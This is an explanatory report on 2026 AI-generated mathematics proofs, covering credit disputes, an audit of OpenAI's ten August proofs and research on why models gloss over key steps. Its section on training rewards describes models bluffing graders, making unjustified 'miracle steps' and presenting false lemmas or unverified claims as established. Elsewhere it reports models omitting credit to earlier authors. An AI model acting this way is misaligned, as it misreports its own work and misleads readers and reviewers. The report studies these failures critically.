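One early dispute was about credit rather than correctness. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the solutions were already in the literature. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but the post credited it with other people's proofs.

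### Ten results from August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, is a short web page, and the proofs are in a manuscript of nearly 250 pages with the same title. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Staff then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model turned each one into a formal proof in Lean.

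Two of the results drew complaints about credit: a new bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, and the first example of a group that is not sofic. Each proof uses an idea that mathematicians had published in the ten years or so before the release.

### A bound on sphere packing

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that do not overlap, and its density is the share of space that the balls cover. In most high dimensions d nobody knows the greatest possible density, but there are upper bounds that shrink exponentially as d grows. In 1978 Grigory Kabatianskii and Vladimir Levenshtein proved a bound of about 2^(−0.5991d), and for 48 years nobody improved the exponent. Astra's bound is about 2^(−0.6044d). In 1,000 dimensions the new bound is lower by a factor of about 40, ignoring factors that change more slowly with d.

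The proof uses a method that Dmitry Gorbachev found and that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found independently. It needs a test function f that is never positive at distances of 1 or more. The Fourier transform of f, written f̂, describes f as a combination of waves, and it must never be negative and must be positive at 0. Now take a packing that repeats in cells of volume V with N centres in each, and add up f over the differences between centres. A centre paired with itself contributes f(0), and every other pair contributes at most 0, so the sum is at most N·f(0). Rewriting the same sum in terms of waves shows that it is at least N²·f̂(0)/V. Therefore

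N/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0),

which limits how many balls fit into a given volume.

Every test function gives a bound, and the difficulty is finding the best bound. Astra determined exactly how fast the best bound shrinks as d grows, which proved a conjecture that Cohn and four colleagues published in 2020. It follows that no other test function can improve the exponent.

The disputed step uses the *Mellin transform*. For a function g that depends only on the distance r from the origin, this is

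Mg(z) = ∫ g(r) r^(z−1) dr,

where r runs from 0 to infinity. Taking the Fourier transform of g then amounts to replacing z by d − z and multiplying by a known factor. A condition that links g with its Fourier transform becomes a condition on the single function Mg.

Both halves of the proof depend on this. To show that no test function can do better, Astra turns any test function into a function g that is never negative outside a certain ball and whose Fourier transform is −g. The positive and negative parts of g cancel overall, so the negative part makes up half of g's total size, and it lies inside the ball. Astra then uses the Mellin transform to show that a ball of radius noticeably less than √d/π contains only an exponentially small share of g, so the ball cannot be that small. In the other half, Astra modifies the Mellin transform of a bell curve to build a test function that attains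 the limit.

Steve Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected on 3 August that this use of the Mellin transform was not new (Miller 2026, *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*). He pointed to Section 5 of a paper he had written with Cohn in 2016. He was apparently reading page 2 of OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a companion document to the proofs, and he took the passage to present the transform as the work's first innovation.

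In the terms used for the June proofs, the sphere-packing chapter has a supporting citation for this step but no credit citation. It cites a 1971 textbook on Fourier analysis and a handbook of mathematical functions for the formula, which is enough to justify the step. The version of 1 August does not cite the 2016 paper by Cohn and Miller. Whoever compiled the bibliography evidently knew of them, since Cohn is an author of eight of the 24 works listed and Miller of two.

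Because the passages are similar, Miller infers that the model learned the idea from his paper. It may have, but a standard formula looks much the same wherever someone applies it, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of copying than the labels from Schwartz's paper were in June. Miller also reports that the 2016 paper was the first result in a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", so anyone checking whether the step was new could have found it.

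### A group that is not sofic

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired. The permutations must combine as the operations do at almost every point of the set, and each one must move almost every point unless it represents the operation that does nothing. The integers under addition are sofic. For example, moving each of a large number of points on a circle three places round represents adding 3.

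Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss asked whether every countable group is sofic. Nobody found an exception for more than 25 years, according to HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network where Gábor Kun works.

In a 2016 paper, Kun proved one of the two earlier results that Astra used. It concerns groups with property (T), a kind of rigidity. When permutations of a set of points approximate such a group, linking each point to the points where a few chosen permutations send it gives a network. Kun showed that, after a negligible number of changes, this network splits into *expanders*, which are pieces without bottlenecks. There may be any number of pieces.

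In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom studied a second group J whose operations commute with those of the first. If the network is a single expander, every finite part of J's multiplication table must occur exactly in some finite group. Thompson's group V, which is infinite, fails this condition. A group that contains V in the role of J would therefore not be sofic if the network could be reduced to one expander.

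The difficult step is getting from Kun's many pieces to the single piece that Kun and Thom require. To show that this cannot be done in general, the manuscript gives an example of two commuting groups whose product is sofic although the second fails the condition. Astra used a group with extra structure. It contains a smaller group Γ and an operation t such that undoing t, applying an element of Γ and then applying t (conjugation by t) always gives an element of Γ.

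In an imitation by permutations, t then carries each piece of Γ's network almost entirely into some piece. To rule out that two pieces might land in the same larger one, Astra uses a quantity that grows with the size of the piece a point lies in. Applying t hardly ever lowers this quantity. But t only permutes the points, so the total stays the same, and any increases must be about as small as the decreases. Because the network of the whole group also consists of expanders, the quantity must then be almost constant within each of those expanders. Each piece therefore lands in a piece of about its own size and fills more than half of it. Two separate pieces cannot both fill more than half of the same piece, so the pieces match up one to one, and a single expander can be isolated for the theorem of Kun and Thom.

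The manuscript does not gloss over this key step of the proof. It spends about seven of the chapter's 17 pages on it and explains in the introduction why the step is necessary. Thom, whose theorem the argument uses, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary" on the website MathOverflow.

The manuscript's abstract credits earlier work, stating that the proof starts from Kun's decomposition and the obstruction of Kun and Thom. HUN-REN noted on 5 August that the manuscript identifies both as principal inputs. In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) also writes that the key ingredient "crucially builds on" this work.

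### The manuscript, the announcement and the charge of misconduct

Howlett reported that both results used existing ideas "without properly citing them". That fairly describes the manuscript of the sphere-packing chapter, but for the non-sofic group it applies only to the announcement, where OpenAI originally wrote that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

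The claim is defensible if read narrowly, because nobody had improved the sphere-packing exponent since 1978 and nobody had found a non-sofic group. But most readers would take it to mean that the fields had stalled, and the manuscript contradicts that. Besides the results of Kun and Thom, it lists several routes from 2020 onwards that would each lead to a non-sofic group if some unproved hypothesis were true. It also describes how other mathematicians had recently disproved a broader conjecture related to soficity.

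OpenAI later changed the sentence in its announcement to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a critical blog post from September, OpenAI kept the original date on the page and added no note about the change.

Miller made the most serious accusation, telling Howlett that OpenAI was deliberately ignoring earlier work: "It seems completely systematic to me, and it points to research misconduct." He is more tentative in his written statement, where he suggests that OpenAI was careless about citations, or that its model had digested the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right source. He writes that he would like to believe the latter. He also calls himself "deeply impressed" by the sphere-packing result and calls such borrowed material "less-critical details".

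Miller said he stopped reading soon after the second page, so he had only one example. In June, First Proof's referees found missing citations often enough to make his suspicion of a wider pattern reasonable. Neither his example nor their findings show that anyone left citations out on purpose.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, took a milder view. He told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the announcement. He also argued that a company doing high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

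OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It promised small updates to the paper that week. One of them apparently concerned Miller, because flyingpenguin found that the manuscript cited the 2016 paper once, for a preliminary step. That citation would not credit the paper for the use of the Mellin transform. Miller added on 16 August that OpenAI had still not replied to him.

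The next dispute concerned unpublished work. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the result. Axios also asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A literature search can find a 2016 paper that a proof failed to cite, but not a source that exists only in someone's notes or conversations.

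### An audit of the ten proofs

Whether the proofs are correct is a separate question from whether they credit earlier work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined the 18 reviews their project had collected by 27 August, which covered all ten chapters. Some reviewers recalculated constants or checked individual lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure of the argument, the writing or the works the proof relies on.

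Sienicki and Sienicki sorted the objections to the ten proofs by what each reviewer had established, without reworking the proofs. Calling something an *error* requires a false statement, an invalid inference or a counterexample. An *unresolved gap* is a necessary step without enough justification for others to check it. An *expository omission* is a missing derivation that a reader can restore without changing the claim. A separate label, *verification incomplete*, covers cases that nobody had checked deeply enough to decide.

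| Chapter | Subject | Reports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sphere packing | 2 | Reviewers did not rederive every estimate |
| 2 | Binary and spherical codes | 2 | Some steps need further specialists |
| 3 | Non-sofic group | 2 | Imported results and nested parameters need careful matching |
| 4 | Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Only one report |
| 5 | Circuits for computing the permanent | 3 | Unclear which methods are new |
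| 6 | Repeated quantum games | 1 | Reviewers withdrew their objection |
| 7 | Closest vector problem | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Hard analytic steps are too compressed to check |
| 9 | Ramsey numbers | 1 | Only one report |
| 10 | Two conjectures about graphs | 2 | One calculation is called "direct" but not shown |

The outside readers found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results. The clearest complaint about a glossed step concerns Chapter 8, which is about Ehrhart's conjecture. The conjecture is that a convex shape in n dimensions has volume at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane this bound is 9/2, and the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reaches it.

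Neither reviewer of that chapter found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones. The stricter reviewer thought several analytic passages, including estimates for Bergman kernels, were too compressed for anyone to verify the proof independently. A section of OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* is headed "The level-one Bergman kernel closes the convexity gap", so the compressed passages seem to be close to the key step. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified, with possible gaps. Lean has accepted a formal proof of the main result, so the doubt is mainly about the written argument and less about Ehrhart's bound.

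The omission in Chapter 10 is smaller. The manuscript calls an optimisation in one lemma "direct", and the reviewers wanted to see the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a flaw in the exposition unless someone finds that the calculation fails.

Chapter 5 proves that computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, requires large circuits. The reviewers thought the proofs were very probably correct, but pointed out that some of the general methods were already established. They asked for text that separates those methods from what is new, which is how the model adapts them to the permanent. By contrast, the audit's account of the reports on Chapter 1 covers the Mellin transform but doesn't mention Miller's paper.

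The audit also corrects a mistake by reviewers. Chapter 6 proves that when two players who share a quantum system play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls exponentially. One lemma assumes that the players' average chance of losing another round exceeds some threshold. The manuscript marks losing with a bar over the symbol for winning. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so in an early reviewer's copy the assumption was about winning, and the lemma looked wrong. The objection was valid for the altered lemma, which has a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

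The audit is less independent than its title suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project, took part in the reviews and wrote the Chapter 6 report that they had to correct. They disclose that AI helped them write and check the article, and they warn against counting the 18 reports as 18 independent reviewers. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that a modest amount of reading had found no serious error by late August than that specialists had confirmed all ten proofs.

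### Mathematicians who built on the results

Later research checks a proof in a different way, because people who reuse an argument have a reason to understand it. Fournier-Facio wrote his paper partly to find out what each part of OpenAI's proof contributes. He kept the matching criterion, dropped the algebra the model had used to build its group, and obtained a new family of non-sofic groups. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Kun and Thom also built on the result and found further examples.

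In October, Sandhu and Thom's *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) used another OpenAI construction to find a non-sofic group among the hyperbolic groups, a geometrically well-behaved class. Sandhu and Thom credit OpenAI with the first proof that non-sofic groups exist. Thom's 2019 theorem had helped the model, and within about two months he was using OpenAI's results in his own papers.

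Outside work supports OpenAI's theorem on the closest vector problem more directly. The problem is to find the point of an n-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. OpenAI proved that even approximate answers, within a factor of n^(1/400), are hard to compute. A mathematician named Song then proved hardness for factors up to nearly n^(1/8). If the definitions match, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, and the conclusion no longer depends on the abbreviated calculations in Chapter 7. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhou independently found a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, which concerns groups and algebras of operators. The counterexample confirms that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

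In a 13 August essay about such results, Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, values human understanding above a collection of theorems, a view close to Thurston's. The non-sofic proof did well by that standard because it gave specialists an idea they could explain, simplify and use elsewhere. But they chose to do that work for a famous problem with a fairly short proof, and they might not do the same for a much larger release.

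### The October release

In early October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer summarised the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time.

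About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. At the time of the summary, nobody had confirmed in general that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. Few people could have read much of the release in four days, so the withdrawals and repairs give a minimum count of flawed proofs, not an error rate.

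One of the most important results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. In a 199-page manuscript, the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called this "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected anyone to prove without also proving the full hypothesis. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so it is easy to compare with the intended theorem. Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

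In another manuscript, the model proved in 62 pages that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other manuscripts from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. The citations are real and relevant, but a reader who wants to rely on the theorem has to check three new proofs instead of one. An undetected gap in one manuscript could undermine several others.

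OpenAI published the prompts and what it called reasoning traces for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues object that these traces are condensed summaries of the model's attempts. Without the other prompts, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI asked the model to justify the hardest steps or to name the sources of its ideas. Petrov and colleagues found that instructions about length alone can change how many steps a model leaves out.

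### Failed attempts and edited text

A published proof gives no information about failed attempts, so ten good proofs could come from twelve attempts or from several hundred. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026*, on the day of the August release, that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve.

The October release does give a total, which Leech and colleagues report as about 4,000 problems posed by OpenAI. The 372 in the release are about 9 per cent of these, and the claimed full solutions alone are about 6 per cent. But these figures measure how often the model produced something that OpenAI thought worth publishing. On the other 3,600 or so problems, the model may have reported that it had no proof, or it may have written confident proofs with a glossed step that OpenAI's checks then caught. The difference matters to a mathematician who uses such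 a model without those checks, and only the unpublished answers would show it.

Selection also makes the published proofs look better than typical output. If OpenAI kept a result only after a formal proof or a careful reader had confirmed it, it would tend to discard proofs with a missing key step before anyone outside saw them. The low number of confirmed errors in the ten August proofs is therefore compatible with the many failures that referees saw in June, when First Proof published every submission.

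It is also uncertain who wrote the text. OpenAI says that the model generated the mathematical arguments in August and that people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, but it has not published the drafts. The careful explanation of the matching step in the non-sofic chapter and the credit to Kun and Thom may each have come from Astra or from an editor who asked for it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, when OpenAI entered First Proof's first batch in February, experts reviewed the model's answers and asked the model to expand some of them. Such requests can lead a model to justify a glossed step before publication.

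*How the Ideas Came Together* does not settle the matter, because an AI model wrote it afterward, working from the original chains of thought and the finished papers to reconstruct a readable story for each proof. The original chains of thought might show whether Astra was drawing on Cohn and Miller's paper when it used the Mellin transform, but OpenAI released only this reconstruction.

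## Why models explain the easy parts and skip the hard ones

Mathematicians and AI researchers have suggested that models skimp on key steps and fail to credit earlier work because of the text they learned from, the limits of what they can prove, or what their training rewarded. More than one of these explanations may be right, and hardly anyone has tested them on research proofs.

### Missing proofs and missing explanations

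In June's submission 3B, the UCLA harness relied on a comparison lemma that turned out to be false, so clearer writing could not have fixed the proof. Inability to find a proof could explain the gap in 3B but not the omissions in 6C, where ChatGPT proved every claim but left out the ideas behind them. A lack of reward for clear writing could explain those omissions. In 3B, it could explain at most why the model presented the lemma as established instead of admitting the gap.

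What a glossed step shows about the model also depends on whether the proof succeeds. If the step is false, the model had no valid argument for it. If the step is true but the proof fails because the step lacks an argument, the model may have guessed, or it may have found an argument and not written it down. If the proof passes, specialists could fill in the step, so the omission resembles those that human authors make and is only weak evidence that the model could not prove the step. Readers could settle some of these cases by checking the logs that First Proof published. If a log contains a full argument for a step that the finished proof asserts without one, the model found the argument but left it out when writing up the proof.

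### How often a step occurs in the training text

Boldt attributes the pattern to the models' training text, where routine steps appear often and new steps, by definition, do not. He calls this explanation likely but doesn't test it.

One difficulty is that research papers mostly omit routine steps, so a model would have to learn to write them out from textbooks, lecture notes and homework solutions. Another is that a model may write more about a common step either because it has often seen the step written out or because seeing it often has made the model better at proving it. To separate these explanations, researchers could use a model with a public training set and choose key steps that it can prove equally well but that appear in the set at different frequencies. If frequency affects the writing directly, the model should still give less detail for the rarer steps.

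Frequency can't be the whole story in any case. In 5A, ProofCouncil argued a new key step in full.

### Steps that the model cannot supply

A model that has no argument for a step may write the kind of text that usually appears at that point in a proof. Boldt similarly writes that models learn to produce "text that looks like a proof". If this is why models skip hard steps, a model should also fail when asked for the missing step alone, and stronger models should skip fewer hard steps.

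In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested both predictions on computer programs instead of mathematics. They gave five models 200 pairs of programs that behave identically and asked for a proof of this for each pair. A model had to state how the two programs' variables compare before and after each part, and it could leave any part as an explicitly marked assumption for a solver to check. Loops are the hard part because the proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop.

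The weaker models mostly assumed what the loops did instead of proving it. In the proofs that passed at the first attempt, assumptions covered 16 per cent of the program statements for GPT-6.1 Sol, but 94 per cent for both GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. When the checker returned errors and asked the models to justify their assumptions, GLM-5.3 reduced its share from 77 to 23 per cent, so it could evidently justify much of what it had assumed. Luna and Qwen still assumed about three-quarters of the statements. Inability fits their results better than it fits GLM's, although the proofs accepted before and after feedback covered different sets of tasks. The format also explicitly allowed models to make assumptions.

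Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for an informal argument about whether two programs are equivalent. Both programs draw a row of pixels in a picture of the Mandelbrot set and reset the variables x and y to 0 between pixels, one at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Both models correctly answered that the programs are equivalent, and both checked the easy algebra, (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. Neither worked out how the variables compare after one program has reset them and before the other has, which an induction over the pixels requires. Opus claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs at that point, but in one run the first program has (0, 0) and the second has (5, 0). Sol wrote only that the resets "correspond for every pixel".

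In the structured format, Sol supplied the missing relation on its first attempt. Opus first assumed the entire outer loop, which covers 80 per cent of the two programs, but derived it when asked. Both models had skipped the step in prose, so a strong model can skip a step it is able to prove. This is a single example, and it is much easier than research mathematics.

### What training rewards

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. In *answer-based training*, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In *step-based training*, a grader, usually another model, scores the reasoning as well. OpenAI researchers found in 2023 that graders trained to judge individual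 steps could recognise correct solutions better than graders trained only on outcomes, as the blog post *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* recounts. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so training on prose proofs depends on a grader's assessment.

Answer-based training rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained this way. The models gave the right answer to 117 problems (80.1 per cent), but only 58 of those answers (39.7 per cent of all the problems) had sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. The study had no comparison model trained in another way, so it doesn't show that the reward caused the bad reasoning.

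*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a *miracle step* as a jump to a correct expression without a valid derivation. When asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, one model tried two wrong pairs, then wrote down the right one with no derivation and checked it only for n = 1. Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a model with four billion parameters, rewarding one for its final answer and the other for how well its reasoning met a list of criteria written for each problem. The second copy made 50 miracle steps in the tests, compared with 175 for the first. It also wrote longer solutions, with more small errors that did not affect the answer.

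This is the most direct evidence that rewards affect how much a model justifies, but it comes from a small model and short-answer problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the results, though human checks found no bias towards either copy. Larger models from 2025 had the same fault less often. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had used bad reasoning every time it answered them correctly, GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, four of them with faulty reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with faulty reasoning.

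When the reward is a grader's verdict, a model's training depends on what the grader notices. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from solutions to school-level problems and asked four small open models whether the answer followed. The models passed 78 to 99 per cent of these solutions. The largest objected to 29 per cent of solutions with an invented fact but to only 5 per cent of those with a missing step. Madiraju notes that passing such a solution is defensible if a reader can infer the missing step. Even so, a model trained on verdicts like these would gain little by writing the step out.

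A model can also learn to bluff its grader. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* compares this with "proof by intimidation", a joking name for the way people get through a proof with jargon, obscure results and the word "trivial". Experiments outside proof-writing show how it could happen. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used medical and science questions, training against a weak grader sharply raised that grader's scores, while a stricter panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger grader, the two sets of scores stayed close. Training on scores for individual steps has the same weakness. In *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained this way soon scored much higher but got hardly any more answers right.

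Researchers could test whether rewards are the main cause by training two copies of a strong model, rewarding one only for a verdict of "correct" and the other for exposition and attribution as well, then giving both sets of proofs to blind referees. If rewards are the main cause, the second copy should argue its key steps more fully and name more of its sources, even on problems that both copies can solve. Mang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test, but their criteria covered reasoning and not attribution.

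### Habits copied from human papers

Human authors also write "by standard arguments" in place of a step, often justifiably. A model trained on their papers may learn the phrase without learning when a reader can fill in the missing step.

*The Inferences We Make Along the Way* gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. Every polynomial of a certain smaller degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to 0, and the task is to prove that P has a non-real root. A common human solution first assumes that n = k + 1, and one contestant-style write-up justifies this in two short sentences. The reduction works because if all the roots of P were real, any k + 1 of them would be the roots of a polynomial of degree k + 1 with the same properties. Gemini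 2.5 Pro and o4-mini never found this reduction in dozens of attempts, but o4-mini could explain it correctly when the post's author suggested it. Human authors treated this step as routine even though these models could not find it, so a model that copied their brevity would skip the reasoning it was worst at.

Imitation explains the long routine passages less well, since mathematicians usually leave those out. For instance, models writing new proofs of Euclid's propositions cited definitions and common notions far more often than the human text did. Models also fail to match human style closely when they try. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs from human papers and had 15 models write replacements in each paper's style. Their image-based detector recognised 92 per cent of the proofs by the five strongest models, at a setting that wrongly flags one human passage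 in 1,000. It did almost as well on proofs that another model judged correct, so it was responding mainly to style rather than errors.

If the imitation explanation is right, a model's omissions should vary with the kind of text it is imitating. It should assert more steps without proof when asked to present an argument as part of a research paper than when asked to present the same argument as part of a textbook.

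### Ideas without a link to their source

A model stores what it learns in numerical weights, not as a library of documents, so it may reproduce an argument without being able to retrieve who published it. The uncredited use of Schwartz's proof in June is consistent with this, but it doesn't show whether the systems could not retrieve his name or left it out.

Mang and colleagues found a related effect when they made their small model give only a final answer, with no reasoning, and looked at its 64 most likely guesses. The right answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems on which the model had made a miracle step, and for 63 per cent of those on which its reasoning had failed in some other way. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed. The link is only a correlation, and it concerns answers remembered without their derivations,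 which may not work the same way as proofs remembered without their authors.

A simple test would be to show a model its own uncredited proof, with no web access, and ask whose method the proof uses. If the model names the right source, it had connected the method with that source and left out the credit for another reason, such as habit or lack of reward. If it can't name the source but describes it correctly when given the title, it has learned what the paper contains but has not connected it with the argument.

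### Whether mathematicians leave out as much

A sceptic can reply that human proofs have gaps too. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is the quality referees are least able to guarantee in long proofs. Huang and colleagues validated their model judge using instructions which state that every published proof contains compressed steps and unstated hypotheses. Referees may object to omissions in a model's proof that they would accept in a colleague's.

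No trial has compared the rates in human and model proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues had the human proofs checked separately, and some contributors revised theirs in response, while the referees read the model proofs as submitted. Huang and colleagues came closer by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 1,100 pairs of human and model proofs of the same statements. But they wanted to know whether errors affected their detector, and told the judge not to penalise brevity or omitted routine checks. The models also had a target length and the rest of the human paper to work from, so their proofs do not show how much they would omit without that guidance.

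A fair trial would mix human drafts with model proofs of the same theorems, all under the same length limit, and ask referees to rate how fully each proof's key step is justified. Human drafts are getting harder to find. Huang and colleagues' detector flagged 17.6 per cent of the proofs they sampled from August 2026 mathematics preprints as AI-written.

Where errors occur may also have changed as models improved. In August 2025, when GPT-5-Thinking was among the newest models, Pixton wrote in *Large Language Models in Math* that a human proof usually has only a few likely points of error, where the author makes a key assertion without a clearly watertight reason. In a model's proof, he found, "every single line is potentially load-bearing and suspect". One model split a proof into cases for odd and even n, and in the even case wrote in passing "Since n/2 is odd", although n could be divisible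 by 4.

Ten months later, several of the failed First Proof submissions were sound except for one central claim, which is closer to Pixton's description of human proofs. If models have become reliable at routine steps but not yet at hard ones, their errors will occur mostly at the hard ones, as a mathematician's do. That would still not explain why the systems so often confidently cite a reference at those steps, even though a system can state which conditions it has not verified, as the UCLA harness did in 5B.

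## What human mathematicians add to AI proofs

When a language model's proof is correct, someone may still have to pick out its main idea, simplify the argument and connect it with earlier work. Mathematicians did this for two results of 2026, the disproofs of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May and of the Jacobian conjecture in July. Both disproofs were correct from the start, so they show more about how people explain and credit AI proofs than about how they repair them.

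### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. He showed that a square grid of the right scale gives slightly more than n such pairs, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for a constant c > 0. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. An internal model at OpenAI disproved the conjecture by constructing, for some fixed ε > 0, arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly 1 apart.

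Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The construction generalises Erdős's grid, which consists of complex numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. A distance √m occurs often in this grid if m is a sum of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances equal to 1.

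The counterexample uses larger systems of numbers called number fields. In the fields that the proof needs, each number corresponds to a list of f complex coordinates, and the numbers with a fixed denominator form a regular lattice in the space of all such lists. Let U be the set of lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Now take every lattice point whose coordinates have absolute value at most R. Adding a member of U to a point whose coordinates are at most R − 1 gives another point of the set, and the two points are 1 apart in every coordinate. Keeping only the first coordinate of each point gives a set in the ordinary plane with at least

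½ × |U| × (number of points with coordinates at most R − 1)

unit distances. The total number of points, n, is at most a constant to the power f. If |U| is at least u^f for a large enough constant u, there are more unit distances than points by a factor that also grows exponentially with f. Such a factor is at least a fixed power of n, which is what a disproof requires.

To find enough members of U, the proof factorises a prime number. Among the numbers a + bi, for instance, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. In the larger fields, a suitable prime splits into f pairs of conjugate factors. Taking k factors from each pair, with repetition, gives (k + 1)^f different products. These factors are ideals, which need not correspond to single numbers, and ideals fall into a finite number h of classes. At least one class contains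 (k + 1)^f / h or more products, and comparing the products in that class gives as many numbers of absolute value 1. In the chosen fields, h is at most C^f for some constant C, so a large enough k makes U as big as the proof needs.

Alon and colleagues identify the novel step as letting the degree of the field grow without limit. Will Sawin, one of the nine co-authors, explains that people had missed it because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and take more and more of its numbers. Every field then gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the range of the coordinates fixed and changed the field. Jacob Tsimerman, another co-author, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He also thought of increasing the degree, but found the prospect "very scary"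 because it is hard to keep any intuition while so many quantities vary at once.

The nine also simplified the argument. The model had used many different primes, each once, and had to keep their number large compared with another quantity that grows along with it. After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if k is large, and the published example uses the prime 101. Alon and colleagues write that, in retrospect, the model's version was "unnecessarily subtle". Their example raises the exponent of n from 1 to only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), Sawin has since raised the exponent to 1.014114.

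The model's proof needed more work on credit than on correctness. Its paper cited the two older theorems that guarantee suitable fields, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumes these theorems without proof in its formal version. But Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper does not properly reference a history of closely related ideas. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used small primes and the pigeonhole principle in a similar way, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built fields with stronger properties than the proof needs. Others had used the same kind of fields to construct codes and sphere packings. Wood writes that if a person had left out such work, readers would assume the person had not known it, but they can't assume this of a model that is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

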